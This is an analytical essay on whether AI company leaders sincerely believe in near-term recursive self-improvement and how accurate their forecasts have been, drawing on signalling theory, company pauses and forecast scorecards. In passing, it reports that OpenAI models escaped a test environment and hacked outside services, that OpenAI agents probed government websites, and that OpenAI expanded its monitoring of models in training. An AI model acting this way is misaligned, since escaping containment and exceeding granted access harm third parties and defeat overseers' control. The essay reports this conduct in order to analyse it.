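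So far, the authorities have pursued simpler falsehoods. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors, who had put more than $42 million into the company. Saniger had told them that AI completed purchases without human help. Prosecutors said that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. They also alleged that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told people it was a trade secret.

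Nate's automation rate was already a fact when Saniger misstated it, so investigators could compare his pitch with his own dashboard. Nobody can check a forecast for 2028 that way. Anthropic's estimate of its present acceleration is closer to Nate's claim than to a forecast, and Anthropic has also cited commercial secrecy for withholding the evidence. Unlike Nate, though, Anthropic first let METR look at much of that evidence.

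## What do companies and employees give up for their stated beliefs?

AI companies have given up training time, trade secrets and perhaps some revenue because of their stated beliefs about AI, and at least one employee was ready to lose most of his family's wealth. These acts are better evidence of sincerity than interviews. But most of them suggest that people think AI is dangerous or valuable, which is a weaker belief than expecting it to soon build its own successor. The biggest sacrifice the companies have offered is to slow down, but only if their rivals do the same.

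### Why a big sacrifice isn't enough

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an act reveals something its audience can't see. He imagined an employer who can't tell which workers are worth 1 to the company and which are worth 2. Schooling doesn't change what they are worth, but the more productive workers find it easier, so an amount *y* costs them *y*/2 and costs the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else.

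Suppose "enough" means 1.5. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so she doesn't get the schooling. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 for the same gain, so he does, and the employer can now tell them apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 everybody gets the schooling, and above 2 nobody does. If schooling cost both kinds of worker the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however expensive it was.

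Product warranties, the example in Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, follow the same rule. A firm that makes reliable fridges can promise free repairs cheaply because it expects few repairs, while a firm that makes unreliable fridges would lose money on the same promise.

An act shows that an executive believes in recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if a non-believer would lose more by it than she does, so a large sacrifice isn't enough by itself. Reputation might also keep executives honest. Spence pointed out that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, but AI executives make forecasts every few months. Repeated false alarms should eventually hurt them, though only after the dates they gave have passed.

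### What the companies have already paid for

Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, and has $131 billion in hand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Executives who privately thought AI was a passing fad would be unlikely to sign such contracts.

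But a company could sign these computing commitments without expecting RSI at all, because executives who expected only many new customers would also need the computing power. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. If it grew as fast for another year, it would reach nearly $300 billion a year, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. Anthropic also raised $141 billion from investors, who would bear much of the loss if the executives had misjudged demand.

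Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public is harder to interpret. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic said releasing it would be too risky. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that the decision was costly. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months with a weaker model, and Wiblin thought Mythos could push it into the hundreds of billions.

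Sceptics reply that Anthropic may have been publicising a product that wasn't ready to sell, with a share offering on the way, in which case it gave up little or nothing by waiting. They also point out that Wiblin didn't explain where his estimate came from, and that revenue is a poor guide to a model's value while AI companies subsidise their customers. Mythos may also have looked more dangerous than it was. In a test on a copy of the Firefox browser without some of its defences, it turned flaws into working attacks 72 per cent of the time. When Anthropic removed two flaws that Firefox's developers had since fixed, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 per cent of the time.

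Companies that sell to businesses don't usually advertise that their product is dangerous. Anthropic also admitted to training mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered, which would be odd if it only wanted publicity.

Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can fear a model's abilities and also lack the computing power to sell it widely. Anthropic's internal launch plans would help separate them. If it had set a date and a price for Mythos before cancelling the launch, it gave up money, but if it had set neither, the decision is weak evidence of what it believed. Even a costly decision would mainly show that Anthropic feared what hackers could do with Mythos, and someone could fear that while thinking RSI was decades away.

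OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no figure for the cost, but describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring of models in training, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

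The second pause affected OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came within hours of a separate OpenAI disclosure, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI stopped training about five days before telling the public, and a company that paused mainly for publicity would be unlikely to wait that long.

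Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its rivals time to catch up, and suspected that public relations played a part. Legislators were pressing AI companies to slow down, so pausing may have spared OpenAI something worse. A company that thought of AI as ordinary software would also switch it off after it broke into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits.

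Pausing may even be a bigger sacrifice for a believer in RSI than for a sceptic. Losing 11 days might matter enormously if RSI is about to widen the leader's advantage, but it is a short delay if AI is ordinary software. So the pauses are poor evidence that OpenAI expects RSI soon, unless its leaders also think RSI would go badly wrong without better safeguards. They are better evidence that OpenAI fears losing control of its models, which by then had escaped a test environment at least once.

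The companies have also given away information. In November, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing it "at a real cost to itself". How much OpenAI gave up depends on the results, though, because a company whose models are improving quickly may be glad to let investors know.

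Inviting in an outside evaluator fits Spence's rule better than any of this, because a damaging report is a small risk for a company that has described its research accurately and a larger one for a company that has exaggerated. Anthropic took that risk when it let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. It reduced the risk by keeping the right to redact anything that wasn't public, which would have let an exaggerating company hide embarrassing details. But METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

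### Promises that depend on rivals

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wrote that the main force behind recent advances had been recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) compares this call with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

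Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did too, though Mowshowitz concluded from its share-offering document that it would accept evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it divides its computing power, and adds that these figures would probably change if companies coordinated. So Amodei's call hadn't yet slowed Anthropic down.

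That doesn't show that he was insincere. Someone who didn't fear RSI would carry on as Anthropic has, but so might someone who sincerely feared it and thought that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful company.

OpenAI made a more detailed offer on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say what the first limit would be, who would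 check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which expresses how unsure a model is about the next word as, roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. A lower score means better predictions. Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own results on an equivalent measure and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage at which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

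A conditional promise costs a company something only if its rivals might accept. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost a company $20 billion, and it sees a 5 per cent chance of an agreement. Its promise then has an expected cost of $1 billion, which a company with no fear of AI might pay for the good publicity. If the chance rose to 50 per cent, the expected cost would be $10 billion, and an insincere company would start looking for a way out of the promise. Kaplan's reply probably raised the chance of an agreement a little, although President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

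We will learn more from how the companies behave as an agreement gets closer. The leading company might welcome a limit that kept its competitors behind, so a company's acceptance would be most informative if the limit stopped its own next model before anyone else's.

### What employees give up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle very powerful AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that his shares made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He kept them because OpenAI withdrew the threat that May, after the terms became public, but he had expected to lose them when he refused.

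Kokotajlo's refusal fits Spence's rule well. Someone who expects AI to transform or destroy the world within a few years has a strong reason to speak freely and less reason to save for old age. For a colleague who expected an ordinary career, the same refusal would have been a much greater sacrifice. But Kokotajlo might have refused on principle whatever he expected from AI, and his refusal is evidence about his own belief rather than the beliefs of the colleagues who signed.

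Resignations in general are weaker evidence, because people in demand can easily find another job. When Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's safety research, left in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). He was working at Anthropic within weeks. His move suggests he was unhappy with OpenAI, but he didn't have to leave the industry or give up a high salary. A researcher who left AI altogether would give up more, though people also change careers because they are tired or have lost interest.

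In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge counts against the idea that they talk about RSI to pay for personal luxuries. But someone who wants to fund medical research also benefits from a high share price, and a founder who gave away 80 per cent of $10 billion would still have $2 billion. Generous people can hold any opinion about RSI, so the pledge is almost no evidence of what the co-founders believe about it.

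Employees with most of their wealth in one company have a good reason to sell shares even if they expect it to do well, though critics sometimes treat such sales as a sign that insiders don't believe their own forecasts. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, out of more than $10 billion the company had allowed them to sell. Some of them may have had doubts, but the sale alone doesn't show that they did.

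Employees may sell shares in their company even if they expect the price to rise. Suppose an engineer has all her savings in her employer's shares. She sees a 60 per cent chance that they will triple in value and a 40 per cent chance that they will fall by 80 per cent, so on average she expects them to nearly double. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, she would keep only 55 per cent of her savings in the shares and sell the rest. A colleague in the same position who saw only a 40 per cent chance of success would keep 20 per cent. Both would sell, so an outsider who saw the sales would also need to know about their mortgages, taxes and tolerance for risk to work out which of them was more confident in the company.

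Keeping shares after a chance to sell them is somewhat better evidence, as it was for the chief executives who held on to their stock options. But it shows confidence in the company's profits, and an employee could expect its coding tools to be very profitable without expecting them to replace her.

### Do interest rates show that investors expect RSI?

Anyone who expected AI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, within a few years would have less reason to save. If enough people thought this way, they would lend less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to ask what investors believe about AI. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is approximately:

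real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss"

"Impatience" is how much people prefer to consume now rather than next year, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. "Doom" is extinction, and "bliss" is growth so fast that nothing is scarce. Either would make savings pointless. With an impatience of 1 per cent, a *γ* of 1, expected growth of 2 per cent and no chance of doom or bliss, the interest rate would be 3 per cent. If people came to expect growth of 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent.

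Even a modest belief in RSI should visibly raise interest rates. Suppose investors had accepted Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance of RSI by the end of 2028, and thought it had a one-in-ten chance of leading to doom or bliss by then. The combined chance would be 6 per cent over about two years and eight months, which would add about 2.3 percentage points to the interest rate on loans over that period.

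When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, they found that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such powerful AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Later data doesn't show investors moving towards the companies' view. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked US government bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple economic model, this means a typical release either lowered the yearly probability investors gave to extinction or an end to scarcity by about 0.13 percentage points, or made them expect slower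 growth.

Andrews and Farboodi take this as a sign that investors pay attention to AI but have become less convinced that it will be transformative, or more pessimistic about growth. They studied only about fifteen events, though, and other news may have moved bonds at the same time. Yields also seem to have started falling before the releases, perhaps because some experts had tried the models early, or because the cause had nothing to do with AI. The data ends before the companies began to talk regularly about RSI in mid-2025.

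Economists also dispute the theory behind these tests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI mostly brought new medicines, people might save more so that they could afford them later. Greater uncertainty could also make people save more, which would push rates down. People who fear extinction may not stop saving either, since they may prefer to plan for surviving. And because expecting catastrophe and expecting great prosperity affect interest rates in the same way, a rise wouldn't show which of them investors expected.

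Low interest rates suggest that insiders haven't convinced investors, but bond traders haven't seen the companies' unreleased models, so the rates don't show what insiders believe. An insider's own borrowing might show that. Someone who was sure that interest rates were about to jump, or that money would soon stop mattering, should want a large fixed-rate loan for as many years as possible. A sceptic who took out the same loan without needing it would expect to spend decades repaying it.

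### Why a sacrifice doesn't prove a forecast right

Kokotajlo's refusal is the best evidence of sincere belief among these acts, because he expected to bear the loss himself and a sceptic in his position would have had every reason to sign. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's decision to let METR in are also good evidence, although the pauses are stronger evidence of fear of losing control than of expecting RSI. Nobody has yet had to give up anything for the proposals to slow down together.

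None of these acts shows that the belief behind it is correct. In Spence's example, the employer learns something true about the workers because the workers know how productive they are. Nobody knows when AI will build its own successor, so a sacrifice can reveal only what the person making it expects. The mortgage managers who bought second homes before the housing crash put their own money behind a mistaken belief.

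## How accurate have insiders' forecasts been?

Leaders of AI companies have tended to expect new abilities sooner than they arrived, often by months, while most outside forecasters have expected them too late. If money, a sense of mission or hiring had inflated insiders' beliefs, we would expect most of their errors to be on the early side. But the accuracy of their forecasts can't show whether the leaders are sincere, because a liar who had seen unreleased models might forecast very well and an honest enthusiast might be wrong every time.

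### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 60 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, roughly as Clark did, and another gives 10 per cent. If it happens, the first scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the second scores 0.81. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.01. Over many questions with these same forecasts, the first person would score better if more than 35 per cent of the events happened.

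One outcome can't establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen. Ten outcomes may not be enough either. If a forecaster gave each of ten independent events a 60 per cent chance when the true chance was 35 per cent, six or more would still happen about one time in ten. Forecasts about AI are also far from independent, since a single trend can make many of them right or wrong together.

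### Forecasts that have come due

Executives rarely give probabilities, so most of their forecasts can only be marked as right, wrong or late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. The table includes all four misses. Quotation marks indicate the forecaster's own words.

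| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed |
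| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Close at Anthropic, far off elsewhere |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A score of 85 per cent on a standard coding test | Mid-2025 | Missed, at 74.5 per cent |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | 2025 | Beaten, at about $20 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
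| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |

Amodei made his forecasts about code in an interview, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. Seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt assumed in Amodei's favour that he had meant Anthropic's, and still thought the 90 per cent forecast had failed. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI was writing about half of the code the company merged, though a few teams had reached 90 per cent. Greenblatt suggested reading "three to six months" as a 65 per cent chance of the forecast coming true within six months. On that reading, Amodei's Brier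 score was 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 per cent.

Within a year, Amodei's forecast was much closer to being true. In January 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). By a stricter count, the company put the figure at more than 80 per cent in May. In most other businesses, AI was writing only 20 to 40 per cent of the code in January, according to Fortune. The article gave Amodei's deadline as six to nine months, which is later than the one he set and makes his forecast look more accurate than it was.

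Amodei's response to the miss is more worrying than the miss itself, because a forecaster who counts a miss as a hit has no reason to make the next forecast more cautious. In October 2025 he said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Greenblatt thought Amodei had an incentive to imply that he had been right, and advised against trusting Amodei's offhand remarks even on simple questions of fact. Deliberate exaggeration could explain the remark, but so could the kind of memory error that led people in the IQ experiment to recall their wrong answers as right.

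OpenAI's result is harder to grade. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) described the target as an "intern-level research assistant" when Altman announced it. Eleven months later, OpenAI decided what counted as an intern and did the measuring. By then its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't make OpenAI's announcement false, since interns also need help, but it leaves outsiders unsure how well the system handles the multi-day tasks in OpenAI's definition. A target is also easier to hit than a forecast, because the company can move people and computing power towards it.

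### A scenario with its own report card

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of recursive self-improvement. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before it was published. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they expected it later than the title suggests.

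AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so an event forecast to take twelve months would take about eighteen. The clearest miss was on the coding test, where the group had expected the best score to rise by 13 percentage points in a few months and it rose by 2.5. AI was also contributing less to AI research than forecast, mainly because the group had overestimated its contribution when they wrote the scenario.

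By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. Then METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

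The group's errors therefore haven't all been on the early side, and its members have revised their forecasts in both directions. Their forecasts got later during 2025, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). People who follow the evidence should revise their forecasts like this. But a forecast that can change by a year or more in one update was never very firm, and it will probably change again.

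In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four unsettled. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was favorable to companies like his former employer.

### Outsiders were often further off

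In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores would be about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

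They also underestimated AI on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. The same people greatly overestimated progress in making hydrogen cheaply and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. On the 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

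The experts Murphy and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. About a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the proof came about fourteen years before the forecast's deadline.

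Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He thinks readers would have done well to interpret "six months" from a chief executive as six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

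Todd's rule gives a rough idea of how inflated the leaders' forecasts have been, whatever the cause. Clark's May 2026 forecast allowed about 32 months. If what he predicted takes one to three times that long, as the rule suggests, it would happen between the end of 2028 and the spring of 2034. But there is no particular reason to expect delays seen in short forecasts to grow proportionally in long ones, and the dates for many of the leaders' boldest predictions haven't arrived yet.

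Outsiders have also made forecasts that were too high, but about things other than AI's abilities. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that people in an earlier contest on a public forecasting site underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters surveyed about 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

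### What Kokotajlo saw in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation rests on his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published more than a year before ChatGPT. *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, so his success can't have come from seeing the company's unreleased models, and he had no job there to defend at the time.

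Kokotajlo's scenario described text predictors turning into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents that work in teams. He also predicted that by 2023 companies would earn enough to pay for $100 million training runs, and that the largest run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) counts all of these as correct but finds that most of the scenario's political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Kokotajlo got the technology right largely by extrapolating straight-line trends, which did not exist for politics.

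We should discount this success a little, because many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and the failed ones are rarely reread. Still, luck is a poor explanation for so many specific, correct predictions in a row.

*AI 2027* repeats the 2021 mistake about politics in at least one place. It describes China merging its AI projects and racing for computing power in mid-2026, but as far as its authors can tell, that hasn't happened.

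### Right direction, wrong speed?

In a comment that Lambert quotes, Richard Ngo expects people who predict an imminent intelligence explosion to turn out "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He thinks that superintelligence won't arrive within eight years, but AI will change so fast that it will feel as though those people had been right.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He considers the claims that recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are close, and separates the direction of each claim from its speed and scale. He leans towards the sceptics, partly because predictions of the largest change in human history need very strong evidence. But he thinks that even the best sceptical arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that none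 is decisive.

If full recursive self-improvement took ten years, a forecast of three years would be off by seven, and a forecast of forty would be off by thirty. The person who predicted three years would have prepared too early, which may be less harmful than preparing too late.

But it is easy to be right about direction. Musk got the direction right but the date wrong when he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Even the annual State of AI Report, which publishes checkable predictions and grades them each year, scores better when near misses count, with 57 per cent if partial hits get half marks and 48 per cent if only full hits count. Timing matters in what companies tell investors and governments about RSI. A share price based on RSI arriving in 2028 is far too high if it arrives in 2036, and a government that rushed through emergency rules for 2028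 might have lost the public's patience by the time it needed those rules.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

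The self-improvement loop sustains itself only if each round of improvements yields at least as much as the one before. As a simplified example, suppose researchers improve a model by 10 points, and the better model then finds further improvements. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, those improvements add only 1 to 2 points, the next round adds 0.1 to 0.4, and the total gain levels off at between 11 and 12.5 points. AI still gets better in that case, but only as long as people keep adding chips, money and ideas.

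Naam gives several reasons for thinking the self-improvement loop is weak. Real research is harder than the tests AI does well on. Producing more code and running more agents brings sharply diminishing returns. Each further advance takes exponentially more resources, and good ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. He still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

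Naam also argued in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic came out about six weeks later, and Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the simplified version, a loop that strong would return about 40 per cent of each gain. That is well above Naam's range but less than half of what an explosion needs, although the loop could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

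### Does success on capabilities carry over to RSI?

Amodei argues that his forecasts deserve trust because extrapolating the same trends has worked before. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that models could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and that people who extrapolated the trends correctly expected them to be writing code and earning billions within five years. He was 70 or 80 per cent confident that the trends would lead to Nobel-level models.

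That record gives some support to the case for RSI. An AI would have to code and run experiments to build its successor, and many sceptics doubted that AI would get this far. Believers were right about these steps, so a sceptic now needs an objection to the remaining ones, such as choosing what to research or paying for ever larger experiments.

But full RSI also requires AI to do the whole job without people, which has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so picking out the best short-term forecasters wouldn't have shown who was right about the long term.

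A forecast of a more capable model can also be correct without explaining why the model improved. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to make about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Someone who had predicted Mythos's scores exactly would have deserved credit for forecasting its capabilities, but not for forecasting RSI.

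Forecasts of RSI may be hard to grade even after their dates pass. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If governments or companies slowed it down in 2027, a missed date would be weak evidence against the forecast. Greenblatt has asked companies for forecasts that can be checked within three to twelve months, such as which engineering tasks AI will do alone and how much it will speed up their engineers.

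Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly what Amodei called a country of geniuses in a data centre, by early 2027, a deadline that is already close. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt considered this unlikely and worried that the company would be slow to admit a miss. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic could say plainly that it was wrong, or it could claim that the prediction came true for a few teams.

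## Should outsiders defer to people who have seen unreleased models?

Outsiders have good reason to believe insiders about what an unreleased model can do. They have less reason to defer to them about how much the model speeds up research, and very little reason to defer about when AI will build its own successor, which nobody has seen happen.

### What insiders can see

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would normally believe the description, but not if you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

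Outsiders who call recursive self-improvement hype lack some of the evidence that company researchers have. Those researchers use stronger models months before the public does. They also know what is coming next and which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish their failed experiments. While one team at Google DeepMind finishes the current version of Gemini, the company's main model, others are already working on the next two generations, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

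SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, was wrong about Google DeepMind in August 2026, when it wrote that the lab was no longer a leading AI lab and had no chance of becoming one again. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and one ranked third in the world on a widely used index. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the lab in August, said it had chosen its research bets six or seven months before the recovery. His staff therefore knew in August about work that SemiAnalysis couldn't see. But they would probably have sounded hopeful even if the bets had been about to fail, so we can learn little from one success about how far to trust insiders in general.

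The insiders' advantage also changes over time. Kavukcuoglu said the gap between Google's internal and public models was large before the first Gemini 4 model came out and then narrowed, though the internal models might look very different two or three months later.

### What they can't see

Insiders can measure what their models do now and how fast they have improved, but not what future models will do. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Outsiders couldn't have worked that out, but the estimate doesn't show whether agents will manage projects that take a year.

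Kavukcuoglu probably has as much access to unreleased models as anyone at Google, and he doesn't claim to know either. Google hasn't reached full recursive self-improvement. On the company's podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry asked whether agents that are good at improving one approach could find a better one, as happened when recurrent neural networks gave way to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Kavukcuoglu thought AI might make such a jump but said he hadn't seen it happen. DeepTech adds that nobody yet knows whether self-improvement will keep accelerating or bring diminishing returns.

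Working at an AI company gives even less insight into the economy. How quickly hospitals and banks reorganise around a better model depends on their managers, customers and regulators, and an AI researcher may not know these people any better than anyone else does.

Access also doesn't remove an insider's bias. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on psychological studies to argue that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. A researcher who sees a remarkable result before anyone else can still read too much into it.

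### Goldman's five tests

Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two disagreeing experts without becoming one herself. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and at how many other experts agree with each.

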